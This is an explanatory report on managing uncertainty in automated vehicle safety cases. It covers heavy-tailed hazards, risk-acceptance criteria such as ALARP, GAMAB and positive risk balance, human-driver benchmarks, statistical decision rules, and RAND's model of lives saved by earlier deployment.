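# Managing uncertainty in automated vehicle safety cases during early deployment

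## Why an automated vehicle's safety is uncertain at release

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, with no human driver, while the system is engaged. The most visible examples are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers through city streets. Every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its developer means it to work. For example, an ODD might include one city's surface streets, day and night, at up to 45 miles per hour, but exclude snow. Any claim about an ADS's safety applies only to that system in that domain, and it may no longer hold if either one changes.

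The decision that an automated vehicle is ready for the public is usually based on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that carmakers typically use the definition of safety in ISO 26262, an international standard for road vehicles, which is the absence of unreasonable risk. A vehicle can meet this definition and still cause harm, and how much risk counts as unreasonable is a separate choice.

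In an example with invented numbers, one part of a safety case claims that the ADS gives way to pedestrians at marked crossings within its ODD. The argument is that engineers have sorted the ways people use a crossing into 40 types of scenario, that the ADS gives way in all 40, and that these types cover what happens on the streets of the ODD. The evidence is 2,000 simulated crossings, 50 of each type, without a failure, plus track tests whose results match the simulator's. A complete safety case combines many such parts to support one claim about the whole vehicle.

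### What traditional safety engineering assumes

Long before robotaxis existed, safety engineers wrote safety cases that relied on a premise they seldom needed to state. Koopman and Wagner (2020) describe it in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* as the assumption that the first unit deployed is already safe enough for full production and that, apart from possible recalls, the design will not need to change afterwards to meet its lifetime safety target.

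A technology is mature, as the term is used here, when that premise holds for it. The evidence from before release is then enough, and field data mostly reveal exceptions. An immature technology needs either further changes after release to reach its target or further evidence to show that it had already reached it. Much of the difficulty is that nobody can tell these two situations apart on the day of release. Maturity is specific to a system, ODD and type of harm. Because fatal crashes are much rarer than minor collisions, a fleet can drive far enough to establish its rate of minor collisions while its rate of fatal ones remains uncertain.

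Machine learning is one reason the premise fails for an ADS. In the usual development cycle, called the V-model, a team writes requirements, derives a design from them, and tests each part against its requirement. A neural network learns its behaviour from training examples, so it has no design that a person could read and trace to requirements. When the network passes a test, the team has little basis for judging how far the result applies to other situations. Software updates add to the uncertainty. Koopman and Wagner point out that repeating a full campaign of road tests before every update would probably cost too much, so some of the evidence always comes from an earlier version.

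Open roads add to the uncertainty. Burton and McDermid (2023) note in *Closing the gaps* that fully automated trains and factory machines already exist, but work in relatively controlled surroundings. City streets are not controlled in this way, and an ADS must also recognise when it is leaving its ODD, possibly in circumstances that no engineer foresaw.

Koopman and Wagner argue that a road test, even one longer and harder than the test teenagers take, is not enough to show that an ADS is safe. The short test works for people because examiners also rely on long experience of how people mature, a minimum age, supervised practice and compulsory insurance. The test itself hardly covers judgement in strange situations. Nobody has comparable experience of how an ADS that passes a given test will behave elsewhere.

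### Three kinds of uncertainty

The crossing example contains several kinds of uncertainty, which call for different remedies. Even if the ADS's failure rate were known to be exactly one in 2,000 crossings, no one could predict how many failures would occur in the next 2,000. The chance of none is about 37%, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. This is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance variation in events and remains even when the underlying rates are known.

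In practice nobody knows the failure rate. A system that fails once in 20,000 crossings would complete 2,000 runs without a failure 90% of the time. A system that fails ten times as often would still do so more than a third of the time, so the clean result is weak evidence about which system was tested. Uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge is called epistemic, and more evidence reduces it. Twenty thousand runs without a failure would almost rule out the worse system, provided that the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones.

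Even a million clean runs would not show whether the 40 types cover what happens on the streets. If the engineers forgot people who cross on mobility scooters, further runs of the same 40 types would only make the case look stronger. Burton and McDermid use the term assurance uncertainty for a lack of knowledge about whether a safety argument is complete and valid, including whether it will stay valid as the system, its surroundings and society's expectations change. The extreme form is what they call ontological uncertainty, the "unknown unknowns", where the developer's model leaves something out and the developer cannot tell from the model that anything is missing. Only something outside the model can reveal the gap, such as an independent reviewer or events on the street.

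Assurance uncertainty overlaps with epistemic uncertainty. A forgotten scooter, for example, is also a lack of knowledge, and so epistemic in the broad sense. Keeping the two separate is useful in practice because repeating the same test can reduce a developer's doubt about a failure rate but not about the test's coverage.

### How a vehicle without faults can be dangerous

In 2017 Volvo began testing automated driving in Australia with a system that had learned to recognise deer and elk and predict their paths. The system could not cope with the movements of kangaroos, which account for 90% of collisions between vehicles and animals there. Simon Burton, then an engineer at Bosch, opens the University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world* with this case and traces uncertainty through each stage of an automated driving system.

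The uncertainty begins outside the vehicle. People behave unexpectedly, the same object looks different in rain, and road signs go missing or change design. Sensors have physical limits, so their data about this scene are noisy and incomplete. Developers usually combine several kinds of sensor and interpret the data with learned models, but the models are also imprecise. The planning software must choose an action based on this imperfect information, sometimes under conflicting traffic rules. The effect of that action is uncertain too, since braking distance varies with speed, weather and road surface. Pedestrians and other drivers then react to the vehicle, which changes the scene its sensors detect next. A serious hazard can arise even when every component works and the vehicle follows its specification exactly.

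ISO 26262 concentrates on component faults, and so misses hazards of this kind. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers them under the name "safety of the intended functionality", and its introduction attributes them to insufficiencies of specification and of performance (ISO, 2022). A specification insufficiency is an omission or error in the developer's description of safe behaviour. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives an example that a simple rule for stop signs would get wrong. If a person is resting a hand on a fixed sign, the vehicle should stop, wait for the person to cross, and go. If a construction worker is holding the sign on a loose pole, the vehicle should stay stopped until the worker turns it to "slow". The sign, pole and person are all ordinary, but the correct action depends on how they are combined. Burton and McDermid describe the wider problem as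 a semantic gap, meaning that people intend more of the system than they have managed to write down. Human drivers fill that gap from context without noticing.

A system has a performance insufficiency when its intended behaviour is described adequately but the system falls short of that description. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones, where people wear such clothing. The yellow clothing is a triggering condition, a circumstance on the road that exposes a weakness in the system and can lead to hazardous behaviour. Fraunhofer IKS (2022), a German research institute, illustrates the idea with the March 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle failed to detect a pedestrian correctly and killed her.

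Under ISO 21448, developers are expected to search for triggering conditions, address each one by changing the design or narrowing the ODD, and then argue that those still undiscovered are rare enough. Burton and McDermid object to the last step because the standard gives no guidance on setting a number for "rare enough", and because the conditions the search misses tend to be complicated interactions between the surroundings and the state of the system, which are the hardest to predict. They conclude that some unknown triggering conditions will inevitably remain in systems this complex.

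### The heavy tail

How much the leftover conditions matter depends on how many there are. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes the situations in an ODD as following a long-tailed and possibly heavy-tailed distribution. This means that a very large number of events are each so rare that a developer's data will probably omit them, but together they occur often.

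Take 1,000 different hazards, each of which a vehicle meets on average once in 100 million miles. Together they appear once in 100,000 miles. Now let a test fleet drive 10 million miles. If encounters occur at random, the chance that any given hazard has still not appeared is *e* to the power −0.1, or about 0.905. The fleet will have had about 100 encounters, and about 905 of the 1,000 hazards will remain unseen. Suppose, generously, that the developer fixes every hazard it has met, completely and at the first attempt:

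| Miles driven | Hazards still unseen | Average distance between encounters with an unseen hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 990 | 101,000 miles |
| 10 million | 905 | 110,000 miles |
| 100 million | 368 | 270,000 miles |
| 300 million | 50 | 2 million miles |

Ten million miles of driving and fixing thus remove less than a tenth of the exposure. With a heavier tail of 100,000 hazards, each met once in 10 billion miles, the total rate is the same, but 100 million miles of testing would leave 99% of them unseen. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a short post by Koopman, warned that for this reason a cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never reach acceptable safety. Repeat encounters give a developer one clue about which case applies. Of the 100 encounters in 10 million miles, about five would be repeats in the first case, and almost certainly none would be in the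 second.

Not every encounter with an unfamiliar hazard leads to a crash, however. If the target is 100 million miles between fatal crashes, and an unfamiliar hazard appears every 100,000 miles, the vehicle has to get through 999 of every 1,000 such encounters without a death. That may be feasible. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* cautions that not every rare case is difficult. A vehicle that slows down when its confidence drops will also get through many unfamiliar hazards. Operators also let their vehicles call on remote human assistants, but the vehicle has to recognise that it needs help, and Koopman notes that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

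Developers hope to shorten the tail with simulation. Pony AI, a Chinese operator, says in its third-quarter filing, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未經審計財務業績* (2026), that reinforcement learning in simulated traffic can solve long-tail safety. Baidu's new simulator can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, according to The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. At that rate, 100 million miles would take more than four years, although a simulator can be far more efficient than the road if it concentrates on dangerous scenes. However, it can concentrate only on dangers that its makers thought of or that its training data contain. Koopman expects generated data to help but not to be enough. He doubts that anyone will solve the training problem in the foreseeable future, and says that retraining on a known case sometimes fails to fix it.

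### The circular problem

Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer who has done about as much as anyone could before release. It has run 10 billion miles of simulation, built on 100 million miles of recorded road data, and checked the simulation with 10 million miles of road tests without an incident. By the arithmetic above, more than a third of the hazards that occur once in 100 million miles would still be missing from the recordings. Based on what it knows, the developer can reasonably expect the vehicle to be safe, but the error bars on that expectation will still include unacceptable levels of risk.

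More driving would reduce these uncertainties, but a test fleet is too small to do enough of it. A hundred cars each covering 40,000 miles a year would need 25 years to reach 100 million miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company and the largest US operator, can cover that distance in six months because it has already deployed. It adds about 50 million driverless miles every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Koopman and Wagner write that "the only way to resolve uncertainty is to deploy", but that uncertainty is also why nobody can justify deployment with high confidence.

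The circular need for deployment data to justify deployment is strict only for rare and severe harms, because supervised testing can provide a good deal of evidence about frequent ones. Developers can also reduce the problem. Burton recommends restricting the ODD until a convincing argument exists for everything left inside it, and a pilot with a few dozen cars exposes fewer people to a mistake. But somebody must still decide, on incomplete evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for the pilot, and a good record in a narrow ODD carries over only partly when the ODD grows. Koopman and Wagner propose positive trust balance, which means accepting a reasonable expectation of safety at release and binding the developer to reduce the uncertainty afterwards.

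### How far deployment has come

Developers have still deployed automated vehicles, and by late 2026 they were doing so on a considerable scale. Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles in over two dozen major cities, according to an International Energy Agency count reported by AFP. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It served 15 major US cities in September (UA.News, *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*). Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September. Apollo Go, Baidu's service and the largest in China, had reached 30 cities by October (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*), though that count seems to include places such as London where it is still testing. Tesla had more than 1,300 vehicles in early December, according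 to a crowd-sourced tally (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

Fleet size is a poor guide to maturity, because these operators have very different amounts of evidence. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Tesla announced its first million unsupervised miles on 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*), and its December figure of 10 million "autonomous" miles may include supervised driving. In California its cars still carry human safety drivers (Teslarati, 2026, *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California*). Waymo (2026) combines cameras, lidar and radar and calls the combination indispensable, while Tesla relies on a single neural network trained on video of human driving. Systems built so differently will have different triggering conditions,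 so one company's record is weak evidence about another's vehicles. A company's record in some places is also weak evidence about its vehicles in others. Waymo's miles come from five cities, and its fleet is unevenly spread. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) repeats Bloomberg figures that put more than 1,200 of its cars in San Francisco in September and only dozens in Denver. In late October Waymo began adding nearly 250 square miles of new territory within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

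## Choosing how much risk to accept

A driving record cannot show that a vehicle is safe enough until somebody has said how much harm is acceptable. Engineers and regulators have several criteria for this, some from railways and factories. A vehicle can pass one criterion and fail another.

### What each criterion requires

The criterion "absence of unreasonable risk" sets no numerical limit. Under ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in its context. UL 4600, a safety standard written for automated vehicles, leaves the definition of acceptable risk to whoever writes the safety case, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out. US law gives the judgement more structure. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) says the relevant factors include the product's usefulness, people's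 exposure to the risk, the severity and likelihood of harm, and whether a feasible alternative design exists. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) finds a similar idea in European law, where being reasonable means avoiding an obvious disproportion, in either direction, between a risk and the effort spent on managing it. In practice, developers and regulators apply the criterion to one hazard or feature at a time, so a developer must justify each remaining hazard but might never assess their combined risk.

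Positive risk balance means that the ADS should cause less total harm than comparable human driving. A German government ethics commission proposed it in 2017, and the German car industry has since treated it as its main guide. A developer has to estimate the rates of harm for the ADS and for human drivers. These estimates usually cover deaths, though Koopman and Wagner would also include major and minor injuries. A vehicle can meet this criterion and still have a dangerous fault that would be cheap to fix.

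Such a fault would be unacceptable under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the main criterion in British safety regulation. Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the next measure would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. Suppose a better sensor would cost £6 million across a fleet and prevent two deaths, and society values preventing a death at £2 million. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the sensor because its cost exceeds the £4 million benefit, but ALARP would probably require it because the cost is not grossly higher. The operator could not avoid the expense by pointing out that its cars already crash less often than human drivers. ALARP is harder to apply to a new technology because the operator needs an estimate of what each measure would prevent, and it seldom has one for rare hazards.

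GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good") is a principle from French railways that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing system it replaces or resembles. Lower risk in one part of the new system may offset higher risk in another. The existing system is not necessarily a human driver in a car, so an automated shuttle might have to be as safe as the city bus. DGITM's *Accident data for safety validation* (2022), from the French transport ministry, therefore lists separate baseline accident rates for motorways, national roads and urban buses.

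Minimum endogenous mortality, another railway principle, bases its limit on the death rate of the age group least likely to die, rather than on the safety of existing transport. The principle puts that rate, for children of about 5 to 15, at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technology may add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 per person per year. For somebody who rides 3,000 miles a year in robotaxis, this allows at most one death per 300 million miles of riding. For somebody who rides 500 miles a year, it allows one per 50 million. The United States averages about one road death per 74 million miles driven, so the limit is stricter than human driving for the frequent rider and looser for the occasional one.

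The standard of the competent and careful driver, which UN, EU and British rules word slightly differently, concerns how the ADS drives. A developer models what such a driver would do when, for example, another car cuts in, and then shows that the ADS avoids every collision that the modelled driver avoids. The average human record includes driving by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so an ADS could beat the average just by staying alert and still respond to a cut-in worse than a careful person would.

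Regulators have also considered setting an absolute target for the death rate. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the UK transport ministry, follows a draft EU rule for urban shuttles. The rule's indicative target was at first one death per billion hours of operation and later one per 10 million hours. At an average of 20 miles per hour, the looser target is one death per 200 million miles. A fleet exactly at that limit would have a 5% chance of driving 600 million miles without a death, so an operator would need about that many death-free miles to show with 95% confidence that it met the target. That is more than twice what Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026.

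HORIBA MIRA concludes that nobody can show, at the time of approval, that a vehicle meets an absolute risk target. Aviation regulators set such targets for aircraft systems, but they have decades of failure data and well-understood operating conditions. No one has found a way to divide a target for a whole car among its sensors, its software and the errors of other road users. HORIBA MIRA would let manufacturers justify the risk using ALARP, GAMAB or positive risk balance, case by case.

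A talk announced in Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025* (2025) objects that these criteria, and minimum endogenous mortality too, are inconsistent with the field record of mature safety-critical car systems. It proposes aiming for "effectively no fleet incidents". If Waymo reaches its reported goal of 20,000 cars and each keeps driving about 50,000 miles a year, the fleet will cover about a billion miles annually. At the average US rate, 13 or 14 people would die in that distance. A brake supplier would not accept a product that killed that many people every year. But an ADS, unlike brakes, must respond to other people's driving, and some deaths around an automated fleet will be ones that no ADS could have prevented. The proposed target therefore suits faults in the vehicle better than the whole driving task.

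### Which human driver

The result of a positive risk balance comparison can depend as much on the human benchmark as on the vehicle. Waymo publishes benchmarks for the places where it operates, based on police reports and local mileage. The figures below are vehicles in crashes per million miles.

| Place | Serious injury or death | Airbag deployment in any vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.10 | 1.32 |
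| Los Angeles | 0.15 | 1.23 |
| Austin | 0.17 | 2.32 |
| Atlanta | 0.22 | 2.77 |
| San Francisco | 0.39 | 1.93 |
| All five, weighted by Waymo's mileage | 0.21 | 1.61 |

The serious-injury benchmark is nearly four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The ranking of cities also changes with the type of harm, since Austin and Atlanta have more airbag crashes per mile than San Francisco but fewer serious injuries.

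An ADS with 0.20 serious-injury crashes per million miles in every city would pass against the combined benchmark of 0.21. Yet its crash rate would be twice that of human drivers in Phoenix and higher than that of drivers in Los Angeles and Austin, and Waymo has driven two thirds of its miles in those three cities. The ADS would pass only because San Francisco's high benchmark raises the combined one. A company could also appear safer by moving cars from Phoenix to San Francisco, without changing the software. A claim of positive risk balance should therefore hold in each city separately, as far as the data allow.

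The type of road makes a similar difference. Koopman and Widen report that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous class of road is about five times that on its turnpike, and DGITM gives almost the same ratio between French national roads and motorways. Death rates also vary by country. Britain has about one road death per 192 million miles, so an ADS with one per 100 million would have a lower death rate than the US average but a higher one than the British average.

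Waymo makes its comparison with human drivers fairer by counting only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it drives, and by giving more weight to the neighbourhoods its cars visit most. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Two other choices change the result substantially. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, and correcting for this raises the human injury benchmark by 47%. An operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, whereas national statistics often count crashes, which involve 1.8 vehicles on average. Comparing the two directly makes the ADS look almost twice as bad as it is.

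The next choice is whether the benchmark should include impaired and inattentive drivers. Waymo uses the average of all drivers because it wants to measure how its service changes safety on today's roads. An ADS that beats this average might still be worse than a sober, attentive person. In a made-up example where impaired drivers cover 3% of the miles and account for 30% of serious crashes, the rate for everyone else is 28% below the average, which lowers a benchmark of 0.21 to 0.15. Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver with "eyes on the conflict" in simulated scenarios, but not as a crash-rate benchmark, because nobody has good figures for how far impaired people drive.

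Crash risk depends on the vehicle as well as the driver. Koopman and Widen describe a "risk subsidy", in which a manufacturer takes a car that automatic emergency braking has made safer than the ageing average car, then adds an automated driver that cancels part of that safety gain. The result is still safer than the national average, but people would be safer driving the same car themselves. Koopman and Widen cite Noah Goodall's study of a driver-assistance feature, in which he estimated that crashes were 11% more frequent with the feature on than with it off. Waymo has also compared its insurance claims with those of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Its percentages imply that these newer cars have roughly a fifth fewer bodily injury claims than cars in general.

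The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, consulted on whether an ADS should match a competent and careful driver, match a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or beat the average driver. No option won a majority. The options suit different questions. The average driver on the same streets is the right comparison for deciding whether a city is better off with the service, while a sober driver in a new car is better for deciding whether the automation itself adds safety. A developer can report both comparisons, and a reviewer should be wary if only the one that is easier to beat appears.

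### Turning a criterion into a decision rule

Even with an agreed benchmark, a developer has to decide what to do about uncertainty. Suppose human drivers have 0.20 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or four in 20 million miles, and an ADS has had three in that distance. The best estimate of its rate is 0.15, which is below the benchmark. The upper 95% bound, the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of three or fewer crashes, is 0.39.

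This ADS passes under a best-estimate rule but fails under an upper-bound rule, which requires the upper 95% bound to be below the benchmark. It could have passed the upper-bound rule over 20 million miles only by having no crashes. A stricter developer might add a margin for unknowns and require the upper bound to be below half the benchmark, which would take at least 30 million miles without a crash rather than 20 million.

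The table shows how often each rule would pass an ADS, depending on its true rate, if crashes occur at random.

| Rule and distance driven | ADS with 1.5 times the human rate | ADS with half the human rate | ADS with a fifth of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, 20 million miles | 15% | 86% | 99% |
| Upper bound, 20 million miles | 0.2% | 14% | 45% |
| Best estimate, 100 million miles | 2% | over 99% | over 99% |
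| Upper bound, 100 million miles | under 0.1% | 79% | over 99% |
| Upper bound with margin, 100 million miles | under 0.1% | 3% | 63% |

Both kinds of mistake lead to injuries. If an ADS with 1.5 times the human rate drives another 100 million miles, it will have ten more serious-injury crashes than human drivers would. If a developer holds back an ADS with half the human rate and people drive those miles instead, they will have ten more than the ADS would. After 20 million miles, a developer following the upper-bound rule would almost never make the first mistake but would make the second 86% of the time. If an ADS could have only these two crash rates, and all crashes counted equally, the upper-bound rule would be the better choice only if the higher rate had been about five times as likely as the lower one before those 20 million miles were driven. Someone who considers causing a crash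 worse than failing to prevent one would adopt the rule at a lower ratio.

More driving reduces both mistakes, but going from 20 million to 100 million miles would take Waymo about five months and a 100-car test fleet 20 years. The delay also depends on the human benchmark. An ADS with no serious-injury crashes would need 30 million miles to pass the upper-bound rule in Phoenix but 8 million in San Francisco, because the human crash rate is lower in Phoenix and it takes more miles to show that an ADS beats a lower rate.

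A margin can be justified because the upper bound covers only chance variation, and only if future driving resembles past driving. Crashes may also not be independent. Koopman and Widen note that the same computer driver is in every car, so a defective update, a power cut that disables traffic lights or an overloaded phone network could affect hundreds of vehicles at once. Human drivers rarely fail together. A margin leaves some room for such events and for hazards the fleet has not yet encountered.

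No formula gives the right size for a margin, and the choice of half the benchmark was arbitrary. One possible basis for the choice is public opinion. Koopman and Widen cite a survey by Liu and colleagues in which people would tolerate an ADS four to five times as safe as a human driver but would broadly accept only one a hundred times as safe. With the benchmark of 0.20, showing a fivefold improvement would take 75 million miles without a serious-injury crash, and showing a hundredfold improvement would take 1.5 billion. Some researchers, however, would release an ADS that is only 10% better than people, because of the lives it might save later. Its developer would need about 3 billion miles to have a good chance of passing the upper-bound rule, so in practice anyone who wants to release at a 10% improvement must accept something close to the best-estimate rule.

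The right margin may also depend on fleet size. Junietz, Steininger and Winner studied the risks people accept in other fields and concluded that the acceptable accident rate for automated vehicles varies with the group of people affected and the vehicles' share of traffic. An ADS twice as dangerous as human drivers would add about one serious-injury crash a year in a pilot that drives 4 million miles annually, and about 200 in a fleet that drives a billion. The risk per mile to a passenger is the same in both cases, however, so a small fleet can justify a smaller margin against total harm but not a higher risk to each passenger.

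### Why a lower total may not be enough

Koopman, a safety engineer, and Widen, a law professor, regard positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient. They argue that a company cannot measure its vehicles' effect on deaths in the first years of deployment, and that even with perfect data, a total would not show who was harmed or how.

Total harm can fall while risk shifts onto particular groups of people. In an extreme hypothetical case, deaths halve but everyone who is harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. In a milder, real case, cars using Tesla's driver-assistance system repeatedly ran into emergency vehicles, and regulators had counted at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death by the time they acted. Such a pattern puts firefighters and police officers at risk even if the average risk falls. A 2020 expert report for the European Commission recommended that no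 category of road user face more harm than before.

A vehicle can also shift risk from one person to another in a single crash. Koopman and Widen propose that once a vehicle is likely to hurt somebody, it should be allowed to try to reduce the harm, but not by steering into anyone who was not already in danger. It could not swerve away from a tree and into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They concede that this rule is probably not optimal if one counts only lives, but they see no agreement on what would be.

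Koopman and Widen's next objection concerns negligence and lawbreaking. A person who runs a red light and kills a pedestrian cannot use a good driving record as a defense. As they put it, "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They would apply the same standard to a computer driver and hold its manufacturer responsible. In 2022 Tesla had to recall cars whose software let them roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Koopman and Widen say that companies that find a traffic law too strict should lobby to change it.

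Koopman and Widen also do not want developers to use another driver's fault as an excuse. In June 2022, a robotaxi began a left turn in front of a speeding car after predicting that the car would turn off, then stopped in its path. A cautious human driver would have waited, even though the other driver was speeding. Koopman and Widen would therefore require an ADS to do better than human drivers both on the crashes it causes and on all crashes, regardless of fault.

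Some harm never appears in crash statistics. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine without hitting it, for example, may delay help and lead to someone's death. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, though nobody has definitively shown that any of them caused an injury. Eleven were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. The area is also among the busiest for emergency calls, which may explain much of the concentration.

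*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the same two authors, bases its definitions on these objections. A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on other aspects of a system. A system is acceptable if a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints. Risk combines the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, with its importance to stakeholders. Losses include injuries, deaths, and damage to property, the environment and society, regardless of who is to blame.

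When risks are added into a single total, a large gain for passengers can make up for a loss to pedestrians. With constraints, the total must be below its limit, the risk to pedestrians must be below a separate limit, and so on, and failing any one of them makes the system unacceptable. Positive risk balance and absence of unreasonable risk can both remain as constraints. Koopman and Widen would also require that no net risk moves onto vulnerable groups, that negligent driving is extremely rare, that the developer follows the industry's safety standards, and that it addresses ethical concerns such as shifting blame onto test drivers.

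Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, share the aim but dispute the definitions. They argue that existing definitions of risk are already broad enough and that the new term "loss" mostly moves the complexity elsewhere. They would widen harm to include any violation of something that stakeholders value, such as physical wellbeing or mobility, so that developers could weigh these values against one another. This works well for blocked fire engines, because somebody could estimate the harm of a delayed rescue and add it to the total. It works less well for risk transfer and negligence, where the complaint is that a benefit to one person does not cancel a wrong to another. The constraints also have gaps, because the definitions give no number for "vanishingly rare" and do not settle which stakeholders prevail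 when their requirements conflict.

### When deaths halve but pedestrian deaths double

Suppose human drivers in a city cause 100 deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians. After an ADS replaces the drivers, total deaths fall to 50 a year, but pedestrian deaths rise to 40. Deaths among everyone else fall from 80 to 10.

This ADS easily satisfies positive risk balance and also satisfies GAMAB. Under ALARP or absence of unreasonable risk, whether it is acceptable depends on whether a feasible change would protect the pedestrians. Under the careful-driver standard, it depends on whether a careful driver would have avoided hitting them. If two million people walk in the city, each one's yearly risk of death rises from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, which exceeds the limit for minimum endogenous mortality. The ADS also violates Koopman and Widen's constraint on risk transfer.

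One objection is that this constraint would lead to more deaths overall. Keeping the ADS off the road for a year would prevent 20 pedestrian deaths but allow 70 other deaths that the ADS would have prevented. Nolte and colleagues similarly warn that a regulation literally requiring zero risk can block the technology completely, because some risk always remains. They also warn that very cautious driving sacrifices the mobility people wanted from the technology.

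The strength of the reply depends on what the developer can do about the constraint. If the cars can drive more slowly near pedestrians, so that pedestrian deaths return to 20 while other deaths rise from 10 to 15, the total falls to 35. The constraint has then led to a system with fewer pedestrian deaths and fewer deaths overall, which a developer aiming only for fewer than 100 deaths had no need to look for. Similarly, Tesla removed the rolling stops at stop signs with a software update, and the cars stayed on the road.

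If a fix takes six months, delaying release until it is ready would prevent 10 deaths but forgo saving 35 lives. Releasing the ADS at once and fixing it in service would therefore save more people, provided that the fix arrives just as quickly. A defender of the constraint might doubt that the fix would come as soon, since a company that already has permission and customers has less reason to hurry. If half of the 70 lives saved are on motorways, where hardly anyone walks, the developer could also release the ADS there first and keep half the benefit without adding pedestrian deaths.

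Constraints that don't allow for chance also block some good systems. Suppose a reviewer checks ten groups of road users separately, human drivers would average two serious crashes with each group over the distance driven, and the ADS is twice as safe for all ten. There is still a 57% chance that at least one group will have more than two crashes, so a reviewer who treated every such excess as a violation would reject most systems this safe. It makes more sense to investigate an excess at once and to block the release only if chance is an unlikely explanation or the investigation finds a cause.

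The conflict may also be rare. Waymo's own comparison, covering its five areas up to June 2026, found 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, a larger reduction than for injury crashes overall. The same may not be true of deaths or of other companies.

In the remaining cases, the developer can neither fix the problem nor confine the cars to safer roads, and the disagreement is moral. If everybody in the city walks and rides about equally, each person's chance of being killed falls by half, and it is hard to see who could object. But if the people who walk are mostly children, or people who cannot afford the fare, they bear twice the risk so that others can travel more safely, and fewer deaths overall do not answer their objection.

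## Whether future benefits justify early risk

Some researchers and advocates argue for accepting a higher risk of harm during early deployment so that safer vehicles can replace human drivers sooner. They reason that developers learn things from driving on public roads that they would otherwise learn slowly or not at all.

*With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a commentary by Nidhi Kalra of the US research institute RAND, considers a strong form of this argument. Kalra suggests that allowing vehicles "not quite as safe" as human drivers might save more lives overall if developers improve them fast enough, but adds that a public backlash after a crash might instead stop the industry. A weaker form concerns vehicles already slightly safer than human drivers. Releasing them causes no extra deaths on average, so the only question is whether to wait for better ones. People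 often confuse the two forms, but the best-known estimates of lives saved support only the weaker one.

### The RAND model

Those estimates come from *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), which compares three policies for the United States. The first allows consumers to use automated vehicles once the vehicles are 10% safer than the average human driver. The second requires them to be 75% safer, and the third 90% safer.

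*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates the deaths in each year with and without automated vehicles, using main assumptions supplied by the user. These include the growth in travel, the future safety of ordinary cars, how quickly people adopt automated vehicles, how much extra travel those vehicles create, how safe they are at first and later, and whether older automated vehicles can be upgraded.

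The researchers examined 500 scenarios, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them:

| | Release when 10% safer | Release when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Vehicles about 90% safer than human drivers | 2035 | 2040 |
| Vehicles drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

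From 2040 onwards the vehicles are about equally safe in both scenarios. Most of the difference of 520,000 lives therefore comes from earlier adoption, and only a little from faster learning.

Over 30 years, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones under every combination of conditions the researchers tried, and under nearly every one over 15 years, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. In the worst cases, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. Waiting saved about as many lives as the 10% policy only if vehicles improved rapidly without widespread deployment, which *The Enemy of Good* calls implausible.

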